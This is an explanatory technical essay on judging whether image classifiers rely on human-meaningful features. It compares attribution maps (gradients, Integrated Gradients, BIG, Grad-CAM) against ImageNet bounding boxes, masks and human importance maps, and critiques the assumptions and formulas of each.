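# Using human-drawn bounding boxes to measure whether a vision model relies on features that are meaningful to people

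## What the measurement is meant to show

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "cat" or "anchor". Feature alignment is the degree to which the classifier relies on parts of the photograph that people would also use to choose the label. Researchers estimate it by overlaying an attribution map, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the classifier's output, and a bounding box, a rectangle that a person has drawn around the object, on the same photograph. If most of the attribution falls inside the box, they take this as a sign that the classifier relies on the object. If much of it falls outside, the classifier may be relying on something else in the scene.

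Suppose two classifiers correctly label a photograph of a cat on a couch as "cat". One relies on the cat's face and eyes, while the other relies on the couch, because couches appeared in most of the cat pictures in its training data. This example comes from Wang (2023), *On the Feature Alignment of Deep Vision Models*, a Carnegie Mellon University doctoral thesis that gives the fullest account of the method. Ordinary training rewards correct labels and does nothing to rule out the second classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that a classifier will use any signal that helps it predict the label. Training therefore doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over another pattern that predicts the label equally well.

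Developers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a test set of photographs held back from training. These normally come from the same source as the training photographs, so if the cats in one set lie on couches, the cats in the other do too, and a classifier that relies on the couch scores well, as does one that relies on the cat. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could separate the two classes by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Testing it on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule it has learned. The small network in the example had learned position, and its accuracy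 fell to the level of guessing once the shapes appeared in other places.

Large classifiers have the same problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Only the random seed differed between training runs. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points, and a copy's rank on the first test was a poor predictor of its rank on the second. Models with nearly identical test accuracy can therefore behave quite differently on other images, though the experiment does not reveal which features each copy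 used.

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical classifier that labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball, and tennis balls appeared with dogs in training. They say that such a classifier lacks "conceptual soundness", which is close to what Wang means by feature alignment.

### Same answers and same features

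Wang distinguishes output alignment from feature alignment. A classifier has output alignment if its labels agree with those of a person who has the knowledge and tools for the task. (The term has nothing to do with whether the labels are ethical.) It has feature alignment if it reaches those labels from features that such a person would use. Developers ultimately want output alignment, but nobody can check it on every possible photograph. So Wang looks for a condition that any output-aligned classifier would have to meet. A classifier that fails this condition is suspect, even if nobody has yet found a photograph it mislabels.

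Wang calls feature alignment "likely to be necessary" for output alignment, arguing that a model without features similar to people's does not mimic them. It is probably not sufficient, since the model would also have to reason from those features as people do. For example, a classifier could rely on the same ears and muzzle that people use to identify an animal and still mislabel it as a fox.

The argument depends mostly on the claim of necessity, and whether that claim is true depends on what counts as having the same outputs. On the strictest reading, two functions have the same outputs only if they return the same numbers for every possible input, including pictures nobody would ever take, such as the couch with the cat painted out or the cat with a single pixel brightened. Any measure of importance that depends only on inputs and outputs must then give the same result for both functions.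 *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires this of attribution methods and calls it "implementation invariance". It follows that if the important features differ, the outputs must differ on some input. Wang is right on this reading, but that input may be one that no user will ever present.

The claim that equal outputs require equal features fails on a weaker reading. If every cat photograph in the world contained a couch, and no other photograph did, a classifier that detects couches would always agree with people about which photographs show cats. This isn't true of cats, but it is roughly true of other objects in many datasets, such as cows, which appear on grass. Geirhos and colleagues warn against the "same strategy assumption", which is inferring from human-like performance that a system must be using a human-like method. The claim comes close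 to making that assumption unless the outputs agree well beyond the photographs in the dataset.

There is also a more technical gap. A classifier does not produce a label directly. It first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_m))

Here f_i is the logit for class i, p_i is the corresponding probability, and m is the number of classes. The label is the class with the highest score. Adding the same quantity g to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, even if g depends on the photograph, because the factor exp(g) cancels from the numerator and denominator. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that this adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit, meaning its slope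 with respect to each pixel. One could choose a g that varies only with the couch. The classifier would then give the same answers with the same confidence on every picture, but a map made from the gradient of the "cat" logit would highlight the couch. Much work on attribution uses single logits. Wang's definitions avoid this problem by assuming that the outputs are already on a common scale, for example because they have been converted to probabilities.

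People do not all use the same features. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, trained three copies of a classifier to tell whether a face is smiling, and all three reached 92–93% accuracy. According to their attribution maps, the most important pixel was on the mouth in 84% of pictures for one copy but in 0.2% for another, which relied more on the nose. The third relied on both. A person can recognise a smile from the mouth, the cheeks or the eyes, so a classifier that uses only one of these is not obviously wrong. Using "the same features as people" therefore has to mean something like using features that some competent person might use.

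A classifier's reliance on the couch is a reason to expect mistakes when cats appear somewhere else. This claim is weaker than necessity, but it is enough for Wang's main intended use, flagging classifiers that may fail on unseen photographs. A low measurement does not prove that the classifier will disagree with people.

### The formal definitions

To define feature alignment precisely, Wang treats a photograph x as a list of d pixel values, x_1 to x_d, each of which is an input feature. (Elsewhere in the literature, and in ordinary speech, a feature is a pattern such as "furry" or "has pointed ears".) The classifier is a function f, and f_y is its output for class y, here "cat". People also label photographs, and Wang assumes that they do so by some unknown function h.

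The first definition says when a single pixel value matters. Add a random amount ε to x_j, leave all other pixels alone, and see what the classifier returns. The value x_j is ρ-important for class y if

E[(x_j + ε) · f_y(x_1, …, x_j + ε, …, x_d)] ≥ ρ

E is the average over many draws of ε from a noise distribution N, and ρ is a threshold the researcher picks. The width of N sets the size of the changes of interest. The width matters because brightening a pixel slightly may raise the "cat" score while brightening it a lot lowers the score. The same formula with h in place of f defines what is important to people.

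Wang intends the formula to capture sensitivity, meaning how strongly the output responds when the pixel changes. As written, it does not. Since x_j is a fixed number, it comes out of the average, and the left-hand side splits in two:

x_j · E[f_y] + E[ε · f_y]

Only the second term measures how the output responds to changes in the pixel. If the noise averages to zero, this term is the covariance between the noise and the output, which is positive when brightening the pixel tends to raise the score. For small noise with variance σ², it is approximately σ² times the slope of f_y at that pixel, so it approaches zero as the noise shrinks. The first term instead approaches x_j · f_y(x). Because f_y(x) is the same for every pixel in the photograph, the pixels are then ranked by brightness.

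For example, suppose the classifier's probability for "cat" is 0.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Pixel A has brightness 0.9 and no influence on the output, so its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Pixel B has brightness 0.1 and a strong influence, with a slope of 2, so its score is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0802. Pixel A scores about nine times as high as pixel B, although only pixel B affects the output. With logits, which can be negative, the order may reverse and put the darkest pixels first.

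Ilyas and colleagues use nearly the same formula without this defect. They call a feature ρ-useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, where f(x) is here the value of the feature, y is the true label (+1 or −1), and the average runs over the dataset instead of over noise. They first shift every feature to have zero mean, so a constant offset such as overall brightness contributes nothing and the product measures a real association. The same step would fix Wang's definition. If the noise has zero mean, subtracting the mean of x_j + ε leaves only the second term. Dividing that term by σ² and letting the noise shrink gives the gradient, which is one of the attribution maps Wang goes on to use. The error therefore affects Wang's definition more than the published measurements, which never evaluate its formula.

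The second definition compares the classifier with people. Let I_f(x) be a list as long as the photograph, containing x_j wherever that pixel is ρ-important to the classifier and zero everywhere else, and let I_h(x) be the corresponding list for people. Take any suitable function that rates the similarity of two such lists from 0 to 1. The classifier has (ρ, λ)-feature alignment if

E[similarity(I_h(x), I_f(x))] ≥ λ

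where the average now runs over photographs from the data distribution. So ρ is the bar that a pixel has to clear, and λ is the bar for the classifier as a whole. Brightness gets in here as well. If the number 0 stands for black, a black pixel has a zero in both lists whether or not it matters, and most of a black cat would drop out of the comparison.

### What takes the place of the definitions

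Wang gives three reasons why nobody can compute this quantity, and they are not equally serious. One is that estimating I_f(x) takes a great many runs of the classifier. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 input features, so even 100 draws of noise per feature would mean about 15 million runs for one photograph. That is a lot of computation, but approximations exist. Wang also objects that averaging over all photographs is as hard as checking output alignment directly. This is true of the exact average, but a sample of photographs gives an estimate, just as it does for accuracy. A sample can also reveal differences that checking outputs on the same photographs would miss. The two cat classifiers return the same label for the photograph of the cat on the couch, but their important features in it differ.

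The decisive obstacle is h, the function by which people recognise cats. Nobody can write it down, or measure a person's probability for "cat" after a change to one pixel. Even if somebody could, the definition would fit people poorly because, as Wang remarks, people hardly react to tiny changes in single pixels of a photograph this size. If the formula were corrected and the noise were small, almost no pixel would count as important to people. Regions and shapes matter to them instead, so a human-drawn region is a substitute for I_h(x) rather than an approximation to it.

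In practice an attribution map replaces I_f(x). Wang sets ρ to zero, so every pixel with a positive attribution counts as important and keeps its score as a weight. This assumes that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the classifier computes. But training can shift a map onto the object much more than it changes the classifier's behaviour. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained classifiers on pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds, with planted shortcuts such as a coloured square in the corner. Training methods that directly rewarded agreement between the attribution map and the garment's outline raised that agreement by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training pictures, for instance by showing the garment alone, improved that accuracy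 by up to 4.8 points.

The bounding box replaces I_h(x), with 1 for each pixel inside and 0 for each pixel outside. Wang considers a survey of volunteers unnecessary because ImageNet's annotators have already marked where the labelled object is. This assumes that people would use what is inside the box and nothing beyond it, but a rectangle around a cat includes some couch at the corners, and people do use surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their expected context, although losing that context harms their answers much less than it harms a classifier's. The box also shows only where the cat is, not how people can tell that it is a cat.

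An overlap score, which compares the map with the box, replaces the similarity function. Using this score means assuming that a model and a person who rely on the same place rely on the same feature. This is harmless in the case of the couch, since a classifier that uses only the couch pixels is plainly not using the cat. The inference is much weaker inside the box, because the same patch of fur can supply an outline, a colour or a texture too fine for people to notice.

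Bang and colleagues made the same three substitutions under the name "explanation alignment" and applied them to 195 ImageNet classifiers. Researchers had earlier used the share of attribution inside a box to grade attribution methods, on the assumption that a good method should highlight the object. Both Bang and colleagues and Wang used it to grade classifiers instead. Sundararajan and colleagues had already questioned the earlier use. In one of their examples, a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, some of the attribution fell on the leaf, which may well have contributed to the prediction. They also could not think of an empirical test that could tell a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. Grading classifiers with the score requires trusting the attribution map, so when attribution falls on the couch, someone still has to establish whether the classifier relied on the couch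 or the map is wrong.

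## Human-drawn boxes as a record of what matters to people

ImageNet's organisers collected bounding boxes to train and test object detectors, which are programs that find the objects in a picture and draw a rectangle around each. They asked workers where each object was, not how the workers recognised it. Treating such a box as a record of what matters to people therefore assumes that everything inside it is relevant, that nothing outside it is, that every part of the inside matters equally, and that the box is in the right place.

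### How workers drew the boxes

*Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection* (Su, Deng and Fei-Fei, 2012) describes how to collect the boxes through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework. The job is split into three small tasks, each given to a different worker. Earlier workers have already confirmed that the photograph contains the object, say a raccoon. The first worker draws a box around one raccoon. The second accepts or rejects the box, and if it is rejected, a worker draws a new one. The third checks whether any raccoon still lacks an accepted box. The cycle repeats until every raccoon has one.

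The main rule was to include all visible parts of the object and draw the box as tightly as possible. New workers first had to pass a test, in which, for example, a box around a young lion was rejected because it left one paw outside. To catch careless checkers, Su and colleagues mixed in boxes they already knew to be good or bad. In a trial on ten categories, only 62.2% of the 6,861 boxes that workers drew passed the check. Su and colleagues then inspected the final results by hand and judged 99.2% of the boxes to be tight. Every instance had a box in 97.9% of the 2,000 photographs, and the missed instances were hard cases, such as tiny or blurred objects.

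Drawing a box took workers more than twice as long as checking one, so only one person draws each box, and usually one other person approves it.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports boxes for all 50,000 validation photographs and about 524,000 training photographs, or about 40% of the training set. The boxes cover only the class that the photograph is labelled with, so a picture labelled "cat" has a box for each cat and none for the couch. If something hides part of the cat, the box surrounds only the visible part, because annotators would disagree about where the hidden part ends. In 2011, the organisers added a localisation task to their yearly competition to test whether algorithms had learned what the object itself looked like rather than its surroundings. This aim was close to Wang's, but the algorithm had to output its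 own box, so nobody had to infer from an attribution map what it relied on.

Russakovsky and colleagues report that the object takes up 35.8% of the photograph in the average class. An analysis page published by ImageNet shows that this figure is the box's area divided by the photograph's, so the object itself takes up less. The class average is 2% for basketballs and ping-pong balls but above 50% for T-shirts, spiderwebs and manhole covers.

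### The photographs Wang kept

Wang measured feature alignment on ImageNette, a subset of ten ImageNet classes put together by Jeremy Howard. He used 1,000 photographs, each with a box that covers less than 80% of the picture. When an object fills the whole picture, its box does too, and we learn almost nothing from it about which features people would use.

The limit on box size is generous. If a box covers 79% of a photograph, most of the attribution will fall inside it even when the map carries no information about the object. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) used boxes to grade attribution methods and set the limit at 33%, which left 11,849 of the 50,000 validation photographs.

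At least half of Wang's 1,000 photographs probably come from ImageNet's training set, which the classifiers were trained on. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, or 500 for ten classes, and its organisers don't release the test annotations. This matters because Wang wants to use the measurement to anticipate failures on new photographs, and a classifier may well rely on different features in photographs it was trained on.

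### Background inside the box

Few objects are rectangular, so most boxes include some background. An egg-shaped object, treated as an upright ellipse with half-axes a and b, has an area of πab, while its box has an area of 4ab. The object therefore fills π/4 of the box, or 78.5%, and about a fifth is background.

Thin objects do much worse. A pole of length L and width w that leans at 45 degrees needs a square box with sides of (L + w)/√2. The share of the box that it fills is

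2Lw / (L + w)²

A pole twenty times as long as it is wide fills its box completely when upright, but only 40/441 of it, or about 9%, when tilted at 45 degrees. Tilting the pole adds about ten times its area in sky to what counts as relevant, although people recognise it by much the same features either way. A cat's outstretched tail has a similar effect, because the drawing rule requires workers to include the tip of the tail and everything between it and the cat's back.

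Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) admit in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that it is "naive" to assume that all features in the box are relevant to the label, though one of their scores depends on that assumption. Schulz and colleagues likewise warn that boxes around non-rectangular objects contain irrelevant areas, and give this as background to their 33% limit on box size. The limit reduces the share of attribution that lands inside the box by chance, but smaller boxes can still contain mostly irrelevant areas. The leaning pole fills 9% of its box whether the box is large or small.

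### Evidence outside the box

A person who sees a blurred white shape on open water will call it a boat, and is right to take the water into account. A box around the boat excludes nearly all of the water. Schulz and colleagues raise the same problem with a locomotive. If an attribution map highlights the rails, the classifier may be using them, and rails are a reasonable basis for expecting a train.

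Annotators sometimes have to use an object's surroundings to choose its label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the whole ImageNet validation set with trained annotators. They show two photographs of white cream on skin. In one, stripes on the face and what looks like a festival in the background suggest body paint. In the other, a bikini, a sun hat and a beach suggest sunscreen, which is an ImageNet class. Either label could fit either picture, and Volkov and colleagues concede that they can only make an educated guess from context. A classifier that ignored the beach would have no better evidence for choosing between the two labels.

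"Space bar" is another ImageNet class. A space bar cut out of its photograph is a blank strip of plastic. People recognise it from the rest of the keyboard, which a tight box excludes. Very small objects pose the same problem. Volkov and colleagues first told their annotators to label everything they could find, but the annotators kept finding objects a few dozen pixels in size that they could identify only from the surrounding scene, such as the wheels of a minivan in a photograph of a balloon. The team then changed the rules to exclude such objects.

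This is probably not very common in the typical ImageNet photograph, which shows one fairly large object in plain view. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared the regions that people pick out as important with the regions that matter to classifiers in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. The regions people picked included less of the context.

Classifiers also depend on context, which Volkov and colleagues tested by cropping photographs to their boxes. The most accurate model, EVA-02, was right on 91.4% of whole photographs but only 80.6% when it saw just the contents of the largest box. Some of that drop has causes other than the missing surroundings. On a whole photograph, the model got credit for naming any labelled object, and a tight crop also enlarges the object to an unusual size. When Volkov and colleagues counted a photograph as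 correct if the model recognised at least one of its crops, accuracy was 92.2%, slightly higher than on whole photographs, though having several crops gave the model several chances. The result still suggests that EVA-02 can usually name something in a photograph from the inside of a box alone.

A low score cannot show how the classifier uses the surroundings. For people, water makes "boat" more likely when a shape already looks somewhat like a boat, but water alone is not enough. A classifier may use water in the same way, or it may answer "boat" whenever there is enough blue in the picture. In both cases, attribution falls on the water outside the box, so telling them apart takes another experiment, such as showing the classifier the lake without the boat.

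### Mistakes in boxes and labels

Wang and colleagues list the boxes among the limitations of their 2021 paper. They found "a lot of examples", though they give no count, in which a box either missed some of the relevant objects or was too big to capture only relevant features. Su and colleagues reported that 99.2% of boxes were tight, but they were checking whether each box fitted the object that the worker had been told to find, in ten categories that include balloons, bears and bottles. A box can meet that standard and still be too big for Wang's purpose because it holds a lot of background, or miss a relevant object because it belongs to another class.

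A box also depends on the label, since the worker looks for whatever the label names. Recent audits have found much higher rates of label error than early ones did. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found five wrong labels, an error rate of 0.3%. Volkov and colleagues put the rate at about 12% of the validation set. They also found that 33.3% of the photographs contain objects from more than one ImageNet class and 3.8% contain no object from any class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, reviewed earlier audits and cited an estimate of about 20% for label errors.

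Much of the gap comes from how carefully the labels were checked. ImageNet's original workers saw a photograph and a proposed label, and said whether the label applied. Volkov's annotators studied each class before labelling anything, looked species up in reference collections, and sometimes rewrote the definition of a class to match what its photographs show. They traced one picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and corrected the label to sidewinder, a snake that looks nearly identical to the viper to a layman.

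A box can be correct even when its label is wrong. The box around the viper is also the right box for the sidewinder, since it is the same animal, so the 12% overstates the share of useless boxes. But one photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, and no box for a pier could be correct there. Another photograph, labelled "computer mouse", also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. The box around the mouse is correct as long as the attribution map explains the output for "computer mouse". If the map instead explains whichever label the classifier ranked highest, and that label was "desk", a classifier that relied on the desk scores poorly even though it used the object it named.

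Missing boxes always make a model appear to rely less on meaningful features than it does. If a photograph shows two cats and only one has a box, any attribution on the other cat counts as reliance on something other than a cat. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) shows that the problem extends beyond ImageNet, with missing, misplaced and wrongly labelled boxes in four datasets built specifically for detection.

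### Masks

A segmentation mask follows the object's outline pixel by pixel. Russakovsky and colleagues considered it infeasible to outline objects in a collection of more than a million photographs, but later projects, such as ImageNet-S, have added masks for part of ImageNet. Wang accepts that a mask is more precise than a box because it includes fewer unrelated pixels.

A mask solves the problems with the leaning pole and the corners around the cat, but the other difficulties remain. A boat's mask excludes the water just as its box does, and a mask drawn for the wrong label is as wrong as a box would be. A mask also gives every pixel of the cat the same weight, from the eyes to the middle of the back.

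Masks also have a drawback, which is that they count every pixel outside the object as irrelevant. A person or classifier that recognises a cat by its outline relies on the contrast between the cat and the background, and so uses pixels on both sides of the edge. A box usually includes the outer pixels, except where the cat touches the sides of the box. A mask could also lower the score of a classifier that relies only on the cat if the attribution map is blurry, because the blur spreads importance from pixels just inside the edge to pixels just outside it.

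### Maps of what people find important

Researchers can also ask people directly which parts of an image matter. Fel and colleagues describe two online games that did this with ImageNet photographs. In both, one player sees a photograph and marks the regions that seem important for recognising the object. Those regions appear on a blank canvas shown to a partner, who tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The importance of a pixel is the probability that a player marked it. The resulting human importance map shows degrees of importance, whereas a box only separates the pixels inside it from those outside.

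The first game, Clicktionary, had two human players and produced maps for 200 photographs. The second, ClickMe, replaced the guessing player with VGG16, an older image classifier, which made it possible to collect maps for 196,499 photographs. But players who want VGG16 to guess quickly have a reason to mark whatever it responds to, so the ClickMe maps may partly reflect a classifier's features. That would make them less suitable as a standard for judging classifiers. Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable.

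On animals, the players mostly marked parts of the face, and on other objects they mostly marked the parts that make them usable, such as the spade of a shovel. A box around a bear gives its flank the same weight as its muzzle, and because the flank is larger, most of the box covers areas that few players marked. A classifier that recognised bears by a patch of brown fur would therefore score well if it were compared with the box, but poorly if it were compared with the map of the players' marks.

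People also agree with each other reasonably well. Fel and colleagues repeatedly split the players at random into two halves, made a map from each half, and compared the maps by rank correlation, which is 1 when both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.66. Part of this agreement is trivial, because both halves mark the object and skip the background, and because the marks tend to fall near the centre of the photograph. A box would capture that part too. But the preference for faces and working parts contradicts Wang's view that a human study could usefully supply only the object's location.

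A map of this kind still depends on the task people were given. *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared six ways of measuring which regions of a picture matter to people, using the same 25 pictures. Some participants rated how recognisable small patches were. Others had to notice whether a dot had moved, or to reproduce a dot's position from memory. The other three measures came from existing eye-tracking recordings of people looking freely, searching for a named object, or searching for whatever stood out. Correlations between the six kinds of map ranged from 0.14 to 0.86. The three eye-tracking measures agreed closely with each other, but the memory task barely correlated with them.

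The six measures also shared a component, and five of them correlated with it at 0.73 or above. They therefore capture something in common about what is important to people, but importance has to be defined for a particular task. For feature alignment that task is recognition, so the patch ratings and the two games are better suited than eye movements, because people also look at things that do not help them name the object.

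### When a box is good enough

Wang uses boxes anyway for three reasons. They are easy to get because they come with ImageNet's labels, and people drew them. He is also interested in how feature alignment changes with training, so he does not need its exact value.

With existing human-drawn boxes, a researcher can score any ImageNet classifier on thousands of photographs without recruiting anyone, whereas Clicktionary covers only 200 photographs. ClickMe somewhat weakens this argument for using boxes, because it covers far more photographs than Wang used.

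The second reason is weaker than it looks. Wang writes that human labels are "faithful" to the true mapping from photographs to labels, but the person who drew each rectangle chose its corners by following a rule about visible extent. A perfectly accurate edge detector would have produced the same rectangle without any information about what a cat is.

The third reason carries most of the weight, and it holds under a condition that one can write down. For a given photograph, let B be the share of attribution inside the box, M the share on the object itself, and C the share on the background inside the box. Then B = M + C, and the difference between two classifiers is

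B₁ − B₂ = (M₁ − M₂) + (C₁ − C₂)

If both classifiers put about the same share of attribution on the background inside the box, the last bracket is close to zero and the ranking is the same with a box as with a mask. If those shares differ, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the photograph shows a leaning flagpole. The first classifier puts 60% of its attribution on the pole and 10% on the sky inside the box, while the second puts 40% on each. The second scores higher with the box, by 80% to 70%, although the first relies more on the pole.

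The condition is most plausible for compact objects, which leave little background in the box, and for classifiers with similar attribution maps. It is least plausible when one classifier has learned to use the background, which tends to continue inside the box. In Wang's example, the couch is visible at the corners of the cat's box as well as beyond it, so a classifier that relies on the couch still gets some credit. Comparing classifiers on the same photographs does not remove this error, because its size depends on the classifier.

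Errors in the labels and boxes matter less when comparing classifiers, because they are the same for every classifier. Over many photographs, they will often obscure a difference without reversing it. The exception is a classifier that uses more of the legitimate context, which loses points on every photograph of a boat or space bar. If two classifiers score within a few points of each other, rescoring a sample of the photographs with masks would show whether the difference comes from the object or from the corners of the box.

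## Attribution maps as an estimate of what matters to the model

Researchers compare the bounding box with an attribution map, which is meant to show which pixels the classifier relied on. Wang used the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Boundary-based Integrated Gradients to compute these maps, while Bang and colleagues used Grad-CAM. All four methods use the gradient of the classifier's output, but they measure it at different inputs or in different layers, so they can produce different maps for the same classifier and photograph.

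### Four ways to make a map

The plain gradient, which many papers call a saliency map, is the slope of the output for class y with respect to each pixel value:

S_j(x) = ∂f_y(x) / ∂x_j

If the gradient S_j is 3, raising the pixel value x_j by 0.001 raises the output by about 0.003. This holds only for tiny changes, so Wang calls the gradient a "hyper-local" measure. The gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters, because once the "cat" score has levelled off, slightly more evidence for "cat" does not change it. If darker fur raises the "cat" score, the gradient on the fur is negative, and Wang leaves it out by counting only positive attributions.

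Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, starts from a baseline image b, usually a black one. It averages the gradient along the straight line from b to the photograph and multiplies the average by the change in each pixel:

IG_j(x) = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f_y(b + t(x − b)) / ∂x_j dt

With a black baseline, the images along this line are copies of the photograph at every brightness from black to normal. Wang approximates the integral with 20 of them and calls the method "global" because it covers inputs far from the photograph. A black pixel always gets zero attribution, since x_j − b_j is zero. Wang gives the example of MNIST, a dataset of white handwritten digits on black, where the background gets almost no attribution even if the classifier uses it. Similarly, a black cat gets almost no attribution even if the model relies on it.

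Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) uses the Integrated Gradients formula with a different baseline, the nearest input x′ that the classifier labels differently. Wang and colleagues justify this choice geometrically. A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, and the direction perpendicular to it gives each pixel's weight in the decision. Many deep networks are linear only within separate regions of the input space. The gradient at the photograph describes only the region that contains it, and the nearest boundary may lie in another region with a different gradient. BIG averages the gradients across the regions in between, so it covers a larger neighbourhood than the gradient alone but a much smaller one than Integrated Gradients.

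Finding the exact nearest boundary is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it for large networks. Wang instead runs adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that alter the label. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the attacks succeeded for 72.1% of photographs. When an attack fails, the code uses the last point it tried, which still has the original label, so more than a quarter of these maps do not start from a boundary. Wang allowed larger changes for classifiers trained to resist such attacks, and the attacks succeeded more often on them. Comparing the two kinds of classifier with BIG therefore also means comparing different mixtures of baselines.

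The average Euclidean distance to x′ was 0.548. A 224 by 224 photograph has 150,528 values, so with brightness running from 0 to 1, the typical change was 0.0014 per value, or about a third of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The attack changes the image to lower the current label's score, so most of the attributions are positive, which raises one of the overlap scores regardless of where the object is.

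Grad-CAM works inside a convolutional network, a type of classifier that applies small filters across the image. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, A¹, A² and so on, each of which records where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives every grid a weight, the average slope of the output with respect to the grid's Z cells, and adds up the weighted grids:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_uv ∂f_y / ∂A^k_uv

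map_uv = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A^k_uv)

Here u and v are the row and column of a cell. Like the plain gradient, the slopes describe the effect of tiny changes, but in the grids instead of the pixels. For ResNet-50 and a photograph of the usual size, each grid has 7 by 7 cells, so stretching the map over the photograph turns every cell into a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A cell also receives information from a much larger area than its block, so attribution on the cat can include evidence from the couch beside it.

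### Why the maps differ

A made-up classifier with only two pixels makes the differences concrete. Let c be the brightness of a pixel on the cat and s the brightness of a pixel on the couch, and let

f_cat = 10 · min(c, 0.5) + 2s

f_dog = 5.4

Brightening the cat pixel raises the "cat" logit only until the pixel's brightness reaches 0.5. If s is 0.4, any c above 0.5 gives a "cat" logit of 5.8 and the label "cat". The table shows the share of attribution that falls on the cat pixel.

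| Brightness of cat pixel | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients, black baseline | BIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0% | 86% | 91% |

The gradient at the cat pixel is zero in both rows because the "cat" logit has levelled off. Integrated Gradients includes the dark images in which the cat pixel still raised the logit, so it gives that pixel most of the credit. BIG depends on the smallest change that would change the label, which is darkening the couch pixel by 0.2 when the cat pixel is at 0.90, but darkening the cat pixel when it is at 0.55.

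All of these percentages are calculated correctly. Turning either pixel black would change the label to "dog", so the classifier depends on both. But with a box around the cat, this classifier would score anywhere from 0% to 91%, depending on the method and on how bright the cat is.

Attribution methods also disagree on real classifiers. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline and the path, and that researchers should report those choices.

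### What "faithful" has meant

Feature alignment concerns what the classifier relies on, so the attribution map has to be faithful to the classifier. Researchers have defined faithfulness in several ways, and a map can satisfy one definition without satisfying another.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference in output between the photograph and the baseline:

Σ_j A_j = f_y(x) − f_y(b)

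Integrated Gradients and BIG satisfy completeness, each for its own baseline, but the plain gradient does not. In the two-pixel example, Integrated Gradients gives 5 to the cat pixel and 0.8 to the couch pixel, for a total of 5.8. Giving all 5.8 to the couch pixel would also satisfy completeness, so a comparison with a bounding box, which depends on the attribution being on the right pixels, needs more than completeness.

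The infidelity score, which Wang takes from Yeh and colleagues, tests predictions. It changes the pixels by random amounts ε, uses the map to predict how much the output will change, and averages the squared error:

INFD = E[(Σ_j A_j · ε_j − (f_y(x + ε) − f_y(x)))²]

The best map is the one with the lowest score, and which map that is depends on the size of the changes. For vanishingly small changes, it is the plain gradient. Wang counts this in the gradient's favour, but the result applies only to changes too small for people to notice.

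Wang's argument is weaker for Integrated Gradients. The average gradient along the path correctly predicts the effect of one particular change, from the photograph to the baseline. Wang acknowledges that it is not the best predictor for the images in between, but keeps it because a better one would take too much computation. The guarantee also covers only the average gradient, not the map used in the overlap score, which is the average gradient multiplied by x_j − b_j.

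The remaining test is whether the map depends on what the classifier has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of an ImageNet classifier with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained small networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of those labels. A map that barely changes when the weights are randomised or the labels are shuffled cannot show what the network learned from training.

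The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but the result for Integrated Gradients was mixed. The signs of its attributions became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. The outline remains because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's slope by x_j − b_j, which is the pixel's brightness when the baseline is black. Even with random slopes, bright areas therefore get large absolute values and dark areas get small ones. A white boat on dark water would attract much of the attribution even in an untrained network.

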